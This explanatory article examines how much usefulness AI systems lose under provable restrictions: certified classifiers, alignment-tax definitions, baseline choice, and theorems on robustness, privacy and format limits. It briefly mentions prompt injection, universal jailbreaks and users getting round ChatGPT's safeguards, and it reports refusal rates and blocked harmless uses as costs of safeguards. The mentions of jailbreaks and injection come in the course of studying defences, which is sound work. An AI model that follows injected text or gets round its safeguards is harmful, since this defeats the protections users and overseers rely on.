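# How much usefulness is lost when a model's behaviour is provably restricted

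## What a provable restriction is and how its cost is measured

A provable restriction is a limit on an AI system's behaviour that is mathematically proven to hold for every input in a stated class, under stated assumptions. For example, a proof can establish that no sufficiently small change to a photograph will alter the label an image classifier gives it. A language model can run inside software that restricts its output to a fixed format, such as a well-formed database query. An agent (a language model that acts through tools such as an email account or a browser) can run under rules that prevent text in a stranger's email from determining the agent's next action.

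Systems with such a guarantee usually do fewer things, or do them less well, than systems without one. For example, a classifier may mislabel more ordinary photographs, or an agent may leave some errands unfinished. The usefulness tax is this loss, whether it means lower accuracy, fewer completed tasks or answered questions, or more compute or people's time. Researchers measure it against an unrestricted baseline, which is the system without the guarantee. Published estimates of the tax vary widely, partly because guarantees differ in strength and tasks differ in difficulty. But much of the variation comes from how researchers measure the tax, and above all from which baseline they choose.

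### Property, threat model and certificate

Anyone who reports a provable restriction has to state three things. The property is what must stay true, such as that the label does not change, that the output parses, or that an email adds no steps to the model's plan. The threat model is the exact set of changes or attacks that the guarantee covers. The certificate is the proof or computed bound showing that the property holds against everything in the threat model, either for one input or for the whole system.

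Image classification has the clearest definition of a provable restriction. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified classifiers, assumes an attacker who knows everything about the network, including its weights, and who may replace a picture x₀ with any picture x less than a distance ε away. Under the ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") measure of distance, ε caps the change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Under the ℓ₂ measure, ε caps the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. A rotated photograph usually falls outside both limits, so a certificate for either one doesn't cover it.

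A network gives each possible label a score and answers with the highest-scoring one. To certify a picture whose true label is y₀, a verifier looks for the smallest value of the margin, score(y₀) − score(y′), within distance ε of the picture, for each wrong label y′. If the smallest margin is above zero for every wrong label, no change within that distance can alter the answer, and the picture is certified. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the verifier can show this.

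Three numbers then describe a certified classifier: its clean accuracy, its certified accuracy and the chosen radius. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that it labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which it also has a certificate at the chosen radius, so the figure can't be interpreted unless the radius is given.

A guarantee is easy to get if the system doesn't have to be useful. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture has an unlimited certified radius, but on a test set with ten equally common classes, its clean and certified accuracy are both 10%. Likewise, an agent that never acts never breaks a rule. The difficulty is keeping the system useful while the proof still holds, so the amount of usefulness lost matters as much as whether a certificate exists.

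Outside image classification, guarantees depend more on assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) splits the problem into a safety specification (which effects are acceptable), a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings) and a verifier that produces the proof. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, so if that model omits some way an action can hurt someone, a system with a valid proof can still cause that harm. More modest guarantees depend on assumptions too, on a smaller scale. For example, a proof that untrusted email cannot trigger a payment assumes that the surrounding software correctly marks which data came from the email.

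### Kinds of guarantee

Some certificates are certain and others hold with a stated probability. A deterministic verifier never certifies a picture that an attacker could flip. A probabilistic verifier may do so with a probability of at most α, which its user sets beforehand, for example at 0.1%. This is the probability that the verifier's own random sampling leads to a wrong certificate, so an α of 0.1% does not mean that 99.9% of attacks will fail. Given 10,000 vulnerable pictures, a verifier with that α would wrongly certify at most ten on average. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a similar range for whole systems, from a formal proof covering all inputs to a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. They also accept estimates that converge on such a bound as computation grows, though these fall short of a proof.

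A verifier can also fail to certify a picture that no attacker could flip. Li and colleagues call a verifier incomplete if this sometimes happens and complete if it never does. Complete verification is NP-complete, so in the worst case the running time of every known method grows exponentially with the size of the network. Practical verifiers instead compute a lower bound on the margin, which is faster, but the bound is often much too low. Certified accuracy therefore understates how robust a network is, while accuracy under the best known attacks overstates it. Part of the loss of usefulness also comes from the proof method, because developers train networks to be easy to verify, which is a separate demand from being robust.

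The cost also depends on where the guarantee is placed. Robust training builds the restriction into the network's weights by adding terms from the verifier's bound to the training objective. Because the network uses the same weights for every input, this can also reduce accuracy on ordinary, unattacked pictures. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and put the guarantee in the software around it. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) does this by matching common threats to language-model systems with a kind of certificate for each. It uses a Hoare certificate for unsafe tool use, based on the logic in which each step of a program has a condition that must hold before it and another that will hold after it. It uses a type system with non-interference for instructions hidden in retrieved documents. Non-interference is a standard property in computer security under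 which untrusted data cannot influence trusted results.

Those hidden instructions are an example of prompt injection, which is text in a web page, email or file that an agent treats as an instruction. Control-flow integrity guarantees that untrusted data cannot add actions to the plan the agent made from the user's request. A security policy is a rule about which data may be used in which action, and the software checks it before each tool call. For example, a policy might let the "send" command use an address from the user's contact list but not one that appeared in an attachment. If the attachment's address is the right one, someone has to make an endorsement, which is an explicit, recorded decision to use a piece of untrusted data as if it were trusted.

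A guarantee enforced by software around the model covers only what that software can check. Software that enforces a format can ensure that every output is a valid database query, but not that the query requests the right data. The model keeps all its abilities, however, so usefulness tends to be lost through blocked tasks and extra questions to the user rather than through a general decline in performance.

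### Safeguards that developers only test

Most safeguards on today's language models have no certificate. In refusal training, a developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests until it declines them, then hires people to look for phrasings that still get through. This search can find failures but can't show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, yet users got round its precautions within a day. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks (techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request) in every system it tested, although finding them now takes experts longer for some models. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 describes breaking the model's cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)",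 a careful claim of the kind that testing can support.

One successful attack inside the certified radius disproves a certificate, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out. A single failure does not disprove a defence's measured success rate of 95%, because that rate already allows for failures. *Controllable AI* (2026) adds that developers can overfit or game a fixed benchmark, whereas a certificate does not depend on any particular collection of prompts and comes with the conditions under which it can fail.

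Testing can still produce estimates of how often a system fails, and sometimes good ones. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver's intervention probably fails less than once per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. They give the example of other motorists growing used to these cars and driving more aggressively around them. Attackers change the conditions deliberately, so the inference is much weaker for security than for something like road wear.

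A certificate is not always the better safeguard. Refusal training can target harms that nobody has managed to write down as a formal property, and a certificate for the wrong property is of little use. The usefulness lost to a certificate should be compared with the usefulness lost to tested safeguards, which people have been measuring for longer under another name.

### The word "tax"

The usual term is "alignment tax". Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the first recorded use to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent, which he described as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The talk, whose text appeared as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), treated reducing the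 tax as a research programme. When Christiano posted the slides as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax in a comment as "extra technical cost for safety".

The term soon moved from strategy talks to experiments. Wiktionary's later quotations include a 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues, who wrote that larger models incur no significant alignment tax. They also include the 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely used instruction-following model. That paper called for a training procedure without an alignment tax, because a tax gives people a reason to prefer unaligned models.

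*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) distinguishes three meanings that the term "alignment tax" had acquired by then. A performance tax is a drop in what the aligned model can do compared with an unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, such as researchers' time and payment for human feedback. Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, roughly guessed that developing it had cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. A time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to turn a trained model into one fit to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and by the time of the post the same team could do it in three.

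Leike also proposed a common unit for the performance tax, the extra computation the aligned model needs when answering to match the unaligned model's score. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks. The post puts this tax at 40%, but counted the same way as the first example it would be 30%, because the unaligned model also produces one answer per task. Small slips like this are typical of how these figures come to disagree.

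The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that people in OpenAI's human evaluations preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because it is hard to get useful work out of a raw pretrained model. *The case for a negative alignment tax* builds on this and adds that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model. These comparisons are a fair objection to the assumption that safety must reduce usefulness, but their baseline is a raw pretrained model, which hardly anyone would sell. A company deciding whether to add a guarantee already has a model that follows instructions, and needs to know how much less useful the guarantee would make it.

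Current usage is still loose. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, the forum's reference page, counts developer time, compute and lost performance together and treats "safety tax" as a synonym. Research papers tend to choose something narrower:

- *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on a general test suite minus the score after safety training.
- *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only the drop in reasoning relative to the same base model, and sets the tax at zero if reasoning holds steady or improves, so that a gain can never appear.
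- *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) looks only at harmless requests, where a helpful answer is safe and expected, and measures how much worse the answers become.
- *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the capability lost in bringing a model to a fixed level of safety.
- *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts the complexity of implementing a method as well as any loss of general ability, on the grounds that developers skip methods that are awkward to adopt.

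*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews studies of this kind and concludes that they measure different things, and that researchers should report safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The fixed safety level in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* carries over most directly to provable restrictions. Taxes are comparable only when they are measured for the same guarantee, with the same property, threat model and, for images, radius, because any tax falls to zero if the guarantee is loosened enough.

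### The forms a loss can take

Papers most often report the loss in accuracy, because it is easy to count on a test set with known answers. Coverage is the share of requests, tasks or claims on which the restricted system still gives an answer. It needs to be reported separately, because a system that may abstain can keep its accuracy high by abstaining more. An answer also counts towards coverage even if it is worse than the one the unrestricted system would have given.

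Loss of quality and loss of coverage can be hard to separate, as Claude Fable 5 shows, although its safeguards are tested rather than proven. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 with classifiers that pass some queries to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. It said the classifiers would trigger in under 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Independent testers scored these queries differently. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the firm Artificial Analysis saw the fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index and scored the older model's answers as if they were Fable's. Vals AI, another testing firm, published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The measured loss of usefulness therefore depends on whether a fallback is treated as a weaker answer or as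 no answer.

Extra compute and delay are another kind of loss. Some image certificates need the network to process a great many noisy copies of each picture, which multiplies the compute needed for a single answer. A system that generates text until a checker accepts it also uses compute on every rejected draft. Leike's unit shows how far compute and accuracy are interchangeable. A restricted system can often recover lost accuracy by trying more times, so a report that gives only the recovered accuracy leaves out the extra compute used to reach it.

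Each endorsement that a security policy requires interrupts the user, who has to read the question, understand it and decide. Automated benchmarks have no user to do this, so their designers must either count a task as failed as soon as the agent needs approval, which exaggerates the loss of usefulness, or assume an instant correct approval, which ignores the attention the user has to give. Development effort differs because it is needed once per method or per model rather than once per answer, and it can be negligible per user when there are many users.

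### One loss, three descriptions

In a hypothetical example, an unrestricted agent solves 90 out of 100 tasks, and the same agent under a guarantee solves 81. Its success rate falls from 90% to 81%, a loss of 9 percentage points. It loses a tenth of its successes, and its failures nearly double, from 10 to 19.

All three descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on how failures affect a firm's finances. A firm paid for each completed task loses a tenth of its income, while a firm that pays a person to repair each failure spends almost twice as much on repairs.

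The gap between the descriptions widens as systems get better. A fall from 50 solved tasks to 41 is also 9 points, but it means 18% fewer successes and 18% more failures. A fall from 99 to 90 means only 9% fewer successes but ten times as many failures. Whether the tax shrinks as models improve therefore depends on the measure, since the same pair of results can show a tax that holds steady in points and grows steeply in failures.

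Abstention can also make accuracy misleading. Suppose the restricted agent declined 12 of the 100 tasks and solved 81 of the other 88. Its accuracy on the tasks it attempted is 92%, compared with 90% for the unrestricted agent, so reporting accuracy alone would make the guarantee appear to improve performance. Reporting coverage as well, 88% against 100%, shows that the higher accuracy came from declining tasks.

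### The choice of baseline

Every figure so far depends on which unrestricted system researchers chose for comparison, and that choice can more than double the measured loss. The best demonstration is *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), which took 186 image classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for classifiers that resist attack. It compared each one's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on ordinary pictures, with that of several "vanilla" classifiers, which are not hardened against attack. Bunzel objected that papers on robust classifiers report the robust model's clean accuracy but almost never say how accurate an ordinary model would have been.

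These classifiers are not certified. Their developers used adversarial training, which teaches a network to label attacked versions of its training pictures correctly. RobustBench tests the classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Because the results are evidence about a tested defence rather than a proven one, the study offers a method for measuring the effect of provable restrictions but does not measure how much usefulness certified models lose.

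The leaderboard has four tracks. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the mean loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, measured against four of Bunzel's references.

| Track and attack limit | Hardened models | Against the best model | Against the median model | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
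|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit, an adversarially trained network scores 12.0 points below the best available classifier and 7.6 points below the same network with ordinary training. A buyer who can choose any product may care about the first gap. To measure the loss caused by the restriction itself, the right comparison is with the same network, because the best classifier also differs in design and often in training data, and those differences have nothing to do with the defence. Across the four tracks, the loss relative to the same network ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points.

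Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best ordinary model as of the year the robust model appeared. This barely changed the average gap (11.9 points instead of 12.0 on the first track), since the record on CIFAR-10 has been 99.5% since 2020. The choice of which robust models to include affects the average much more. The ten most robust models on that track trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points, about half the average gap for all 98, which include attempts going back to 2018 and one model that trails by nearly 55 points.

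Bunzel found an architecture match for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of those matches use a related network because the model's own network has no published score. One common substitute is WideResNet-40-8, which stands in for the larger WideResNet-70-16. A smaller network would normally be somewhat less accurate, so this substitution probably understates the loss.

On CIFAR-100 the study seems to err in the other direction and overstate the loss. It puts the most robust model, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, at 20.21 points below its stand-in. That implies a stand-in accuracy of 95.34%, which is exactly the figure the study gives for the same network on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. WideResNet-28-10, another large network of the same family, reaches 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss about 6 points. If the study used the same figure for other matches on the track, its average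 of 17.5 points is too high, and the average of 14.0 points from the ten exact matches is a better guide.

The cleanest baseline is the same network with the restriction removed. This comparison is often possible when the guarantee is in the surrounding software, because the network has not been retrained. Anthropic's September 2026 release allows such a comparison for a safeguard that was tested rather than proved. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic attributes a 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, to Fable's cyber safeguards. Architecture and training data cannot explain the gap, because the weights are the same. Anthropic also acknowledged in the system card that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses.

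*Who Pays More for Safety?* uses a similar control for language. A model may answer badly in a language because of its safety training or because it never knew the language well. Only a comparison with the same model before safety training can distinguish these causes.

### Questions to ask of a reported tax

Most misleading figures fail on at least one of these:

- Is it the same model on both sides? A restricted system built on a strong model can beat an unrestricted one built on a weak model, and the result shows only that the strong model is stronger. For a guarantee that lives in the weights, the nearest equivalent is the same architecture with the same training data.
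- Did both sides get the same compute? This covers training as well as use. About a quarter of the hardened CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ track had extra training data, which their ordinary counterparts may not have had.
- Did both get the same number of attempts? Suppose an unrestricted agent succeeds 60% of the time and a restricted one 50%. Give the restricted agent two independent tries, with a reliable way to recognise success, and it reaches 75%.
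- Did both face the same tasks, with the declined ones left in? The mix matters too. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity, so a test full of such questions would show an enormous cost and a test without them very little.
- Was the guarantee fully switched on? A security policy that logs violations without blocking them costs almost nothing, and so does one whose test harness approves every endorsement automatically. The usefulness score and the certificate have to come from the same system in the same configuration.

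## Theorems on when a loss is unavoidable

Researchers disagree about whether the loss of usefulness is unavoidable or due to weaknesses in current methods. A theorem can settle this only for situations that meet its assumptions. The theorems on images mostly concern robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly even after the worst change the threat model allows. Certified accuracy can't exceed robust accuracy, so any upper limit on robust accuracy also applies to certified accuracy.

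### A trade-off built into the data

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a simple task in which the trade-off is provable. Every example has a label of +1 or −1, with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label with probability p and is its opposite otherwise. Each of the other d features is a random number with a variance of 1 and a mean of η for the label +1 or −η for the label −1, where η is only about 3/√d. One of these weak features alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging all d cancels out most of the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time. If p is 0.95, a classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by using the weak features.

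The attacker can change every feature by up to 2η. This is far too little to reverse the strong feature, but it moves the mean of each weak feature from η to −η, so they look exactly as they would for the opposite label. The theorem is that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ × p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

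The proof depends on inputs where the strong feature points to one label and the weak features to the other. In unaltered data, these conflicts make up 5% of inputs, and a classifier that follows the strong feature gets them wrong. Under attack, they make up 95% of inputs, and following the strong feature gets them right because the weak features are wrong. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, because conflicting inputs have the same distribution in both. Each point of clean accuracy lost on ordinary conflicts therefore gains 19 points of robust accuracy, and no other kind of input yields a larger gain per point lost.

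The bound is tight, and the accuracy lost to robustness is smaller than the fall from 99% to 19% suggests. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without an attack, about 5 points below a near-perfect unrestricted baseline. More data can't recover those points, because the theorem covers even classifiers designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples as that paper defines them. The objection has some force, because after the attack nearly all the features are typical of the other class, and even someone who knew the whole distribution would usually assign the altered input to that class. So the example may show only that a threat model can be too broad for its task. The theorem's relevance to photographs depends on whether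 small pixel changes can destroy real evidence about what a picture shows.

### Whether real pictures are like this

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, concluded that they can't, at least at the usual attack limits. For four sets of pictures, they measured the ℓ∞ distance from each picture to the nearest one with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones.

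| Data set | Smallest distance from a test to a training picture | Smallest distance between training pictures | Usual attack limit | Training distance as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicated or very noisy images. In every row, the distances are more than twice the attack limit, so no image can be within the attack limit of two classes.

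The accompanying theorem shows that if any two possible pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to every change of size up to r. This classifier chooses the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A change of size up to r can raise the first distance to at most r and can't lower the others below r, so the right class is still at least tied for closest. The theorem doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' task because the classes in that task overlap.

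The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weak evidence for its assumption, because they cover only a sample and the assumption covers all possible pictures. A sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the same test. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference in any one feature, and two examples with thousands of noisy features nearly always differ widely in at least one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. Their classifier also requires every possible member of each class, which no training set provides.

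Their training experiments are more persuasive. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled about 93% of attacked training pictures correctly but only 44% of attacked test pictures. Its clean accuracy was 83.5%, against 93.8% for ordinary training. The network could classify attacked pictures accurately if it had seen them in training, but it failed to generalise. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised another method's accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% without reducing its clean accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and stresses the amount of training data. An earlier theorem by Schmidt and colleagues, which Tsipras and colleagues discuss, is consistent with this. In its setting, robust learning needs many more examples than ordinary learning, but with unlimited data a classifier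 can be both robust and accurate.

Some of the loss on images therefore comes from a shortage of data, though these results don't establish how much would remain with enough data. People are a useful comparison because tiny pixel changes rarely confuse them. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, even a perfectly trained robust classifier would lose whatever accuracy those features provide.

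### Robustness and model size

Another kind of theorem shows that a restricted model needs more parameters. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A function with a low constant is smooth, and a smooth classifier with a clear margin is robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that if a model with P parameters fits n training examples of dimension d more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √(nd/P), ignoring logarithmic factors. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, although about n are enough to fit the data at all.

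The law assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and that no parameter is enormous. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function of the data is close to its average value on nearly all inputs. High-dimensional points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before the data are drawn. Isoperimetry makes this function nearly constant, so it can hardly match random +1 and −1 labels. Its chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with P parameters can represent roughly e^P meaningfully different functions, so the chance that at least one of them fits is at most exp(P − nd/L²). This is negligible unless L is at least about √(nd/P). Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law can hardly be improved, since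 a sum of smooth bumps centred on the training examples fits them with n(d + 1) parameters.

For a fixed training set, the bound loosens as models get larger, halving when the parameter count quadruples. Doubling both the training data and the parameters leaves the bound unchanged.

Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a good robust model for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call this highly speculative. Robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The estimate uses about 14 million pictures and assumes an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. It depends almost entirely on that dimension. Elsewhere the paper mentions a published effective dimension of about 40 for ImageNet, which would give roughly 0.6 billion parameters, a size that existing networks had already reached. Bubeck and Sellke give a reason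 why such figures may be too low for their purpose, but the range is too wide to support a forecast.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, later dropped the isoperimetry assumption, but their bound for bounded data lacks the factor of √d that made the original result striking. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, recovers that factor under a weaker assumption than isoperimetry, as long as the parameter count, with a logarithmic correction, is no more than 61 times the number of examples. Above that size, the proof gives a weaker bound. Peter also shows that a much stronger bound is impossible for some data, but proves this only where the corrected parameter count is more than about 268 million times the number of examples.

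Peter also describes two results by others. In July 2026 Shmalo proved the original two-layer version of the law, up to one logarithmic factor, without the limit on parameter size. In 2023 Bombari and colleagues showed that one type of model stays fragile however large it becomes, so under the law size is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. The law does not apply if a developer stops training before the model starts to fit noise.

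### The cost of the property and the cost of the proof method

A certified classifier can lose accuracy for two reasons. The property itself causes a loss when even the best robust classifier is less accurate than the unrestricted baseline. The proof method can cause a further loss because a verifier can certify only some of the classifiers that are in fact robust. Better verifiers can reduce only the loss from the proof method. The results so far in this section concern the property, but two theorems show that the proof method can cause a large loss even when the property causes none.

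Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper limit for each number inside a network, but discards information about how those numbers vary together. If x lies between −1 and 1, for instance, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) considers three points on a line, with a positive label at 0 and negative labels at −2 and 2. It proves that no network built from ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero), whatever its size or shape, can let interval arithmetic certify all three points at every radius below 1.

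Suppose such a network existed. Its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it would be 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that when a ReLU network gives the same output at two inputs, the range that interval arithmetic computes for some smaller interval strictly between them includes that output. The computed range for that smaller interval therefore contains 0, and the verifier can't confirm the positive label there. Yet a robust network for these points is easy to build, and one hidden layer is enough for any finite set of labelled points on a line. The whole loss in this example therefore comes from the proof method rather than from requiring robustness.

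Mirman and colleagues offer the three-point theorem as an explanation for why the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60% when ordinary networks exceeded 95%, but it can't explain much of that gap. The theorem rules out only certificates that reach all the way to the midpoint between classes, and the usual limit of 8/255 covers only about 30% of the distance to the midpoint between the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels. A companion theorem applies at smaller radii, but only to networks with one hidden layer. It shows that such a network can't be certified on nine points with alternating labels at half the maximum radius. Earlier results cited in the paper show that deeper networks can approximate any continuous function and still be certified with interval analysis. So the practical gap probably exists more because such networks are hard to train than because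 they don't exist.

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of noise, the largest ℓ∞ radius this method can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. The largest ℓ₂ radius does not shrink in this way.

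The certificate uses only how often the two most common labels appear, so it has to hold for every classifier with those frequencies. One such classifier adds up all the pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold. Noise of size σ in each pixel gives the sum a spread of σ√d, while raising every pixel by ε raises the sum by εd, so an ε of about σ/√d is enough to change the most common label. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and a standard ImageNet crop has 150,528. For the same noise, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius is therefore about seven times smaller on ImageNet, and adding enough noise to compensate would hide the picture.

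A stronger network raises the ceiling only a little. For Gaussian and similar noise, the ceiling grows with the square root of the logarithm of the network's reliability on noisy copies. With two labels, cutting the network's error rate on those copies from 1% to 0.01% raises the ceiling by about 40%.

Changing the method helps more. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds noise only in a low-dimensional space that leaves out statistically unimportant but vulnerable features. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower dimensions, and uses the results to prove an ℓ₂ certificate for the whole image. The theorem does not apply to a network that is robust for reasons other than its behaviour under noise.

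### Rare cases and privacy

Differential privacy restricts what a model may learn by ensuring that changing one training record alters the probability of any training outcome by at most a fixed factor, plus a tiny allowance. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) counts a label as memorised if the model gets an example right when that example is in its training data but probably wouldn't otherwise. Suppose a model would label a rare bird correctly 10% of the time without having seen it. With a privacy factor of 2.7, training on that bird can raise this to about 27% at most, so the model can't reliably memorise the label. A much larger factor would do little to prevent memorisation.

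Feldman's theorem concerns data made up of many subgroups, a few common and many rare. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each subgroup is, and can't work out the labels of many rare ones from the rest of the data. When it has seen only one example of a subgroup, it can't tell whether that example is an outlier that will never recur or represents about one in n future cases, where n is the number of training examples. Failing to fit that example therefore adds the subgroup's expected frequency to the error rate, so the best strategy is to memorise all such examples, including the outliers.

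Feldman calculates the loss for n = 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups, where the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup, and failing to fit one of them lowers accuracy by about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a learner that can't memorise these labels has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate of 15%. The loss comes from the limit on memorisation itself, since it applies to any training method that limits memorisation enough.

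The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear whether such results carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that the loss could be larger than Feldman's figure, because memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of features.

More data reduces the need to memorise. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, measured memorisation as the information a model keeps about its training examples beyond what it needs to know about their source. To recognise one cluster of d-dimensional points among random ones, an accurate learner with n examples of the cluster must memorise about d/n bits. This minimum holds for n up to about √d, and simple algorithms come close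 to it. With 10,000 dimensions, going from one example to 100 cuts the minimum from on the order of 10,000 bits to on the order of 100. The paper connects this to language models, which must predict the next word in many contexts that each resemble only a few passages in their training text.

The standard way of training privately may cause a further loss of usefulness. In *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyse DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence on a training step and then adds noise. They prove that a two-layer network trained this way has a much higher error on rare cases than overall. Unlike Feldman's theorem, this result covers only one algorithm, so a better private algorithm might lose less. The privacy guarantee can suppress memorisation in practice, since tests of *VaultGemma*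 (2025), a privately trained language model, detected no verbatim copying of its training text.

### Narrow output formats

A format guarantee can limit what a language model can compute. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) studies grammars that allow only a final answer from a finite list, such as yes or no. A model under such a grammar must answer after a fixed number of steps, because each token takes one pass through a fixed number of layers. The paper proves that the model can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. The proof assumes the model's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the input.

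Their example is reachability, which asks whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another. Most complexity theorists believe that this problem lies outside TC⁰. If they are right, no model with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of every size without writing out intermediate steps. A suitable model that may write them out can solve it, because it can use each extra token to carry out one more step of an ordinary algorithm.

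The remedy follows from the proof. Banerjee and colleagues extend the grammar to allow free reasoning before a strictly formatted answer, and show that this restores the lost computing power. The format guarantee still holds for software that reads only the answer, but it no longer covers the reasoning text. The theorem does not establish how much accuracy a particular model loses on inputs of ordinary size, where a single pass may well be enough.

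### Which limits weaken with scale

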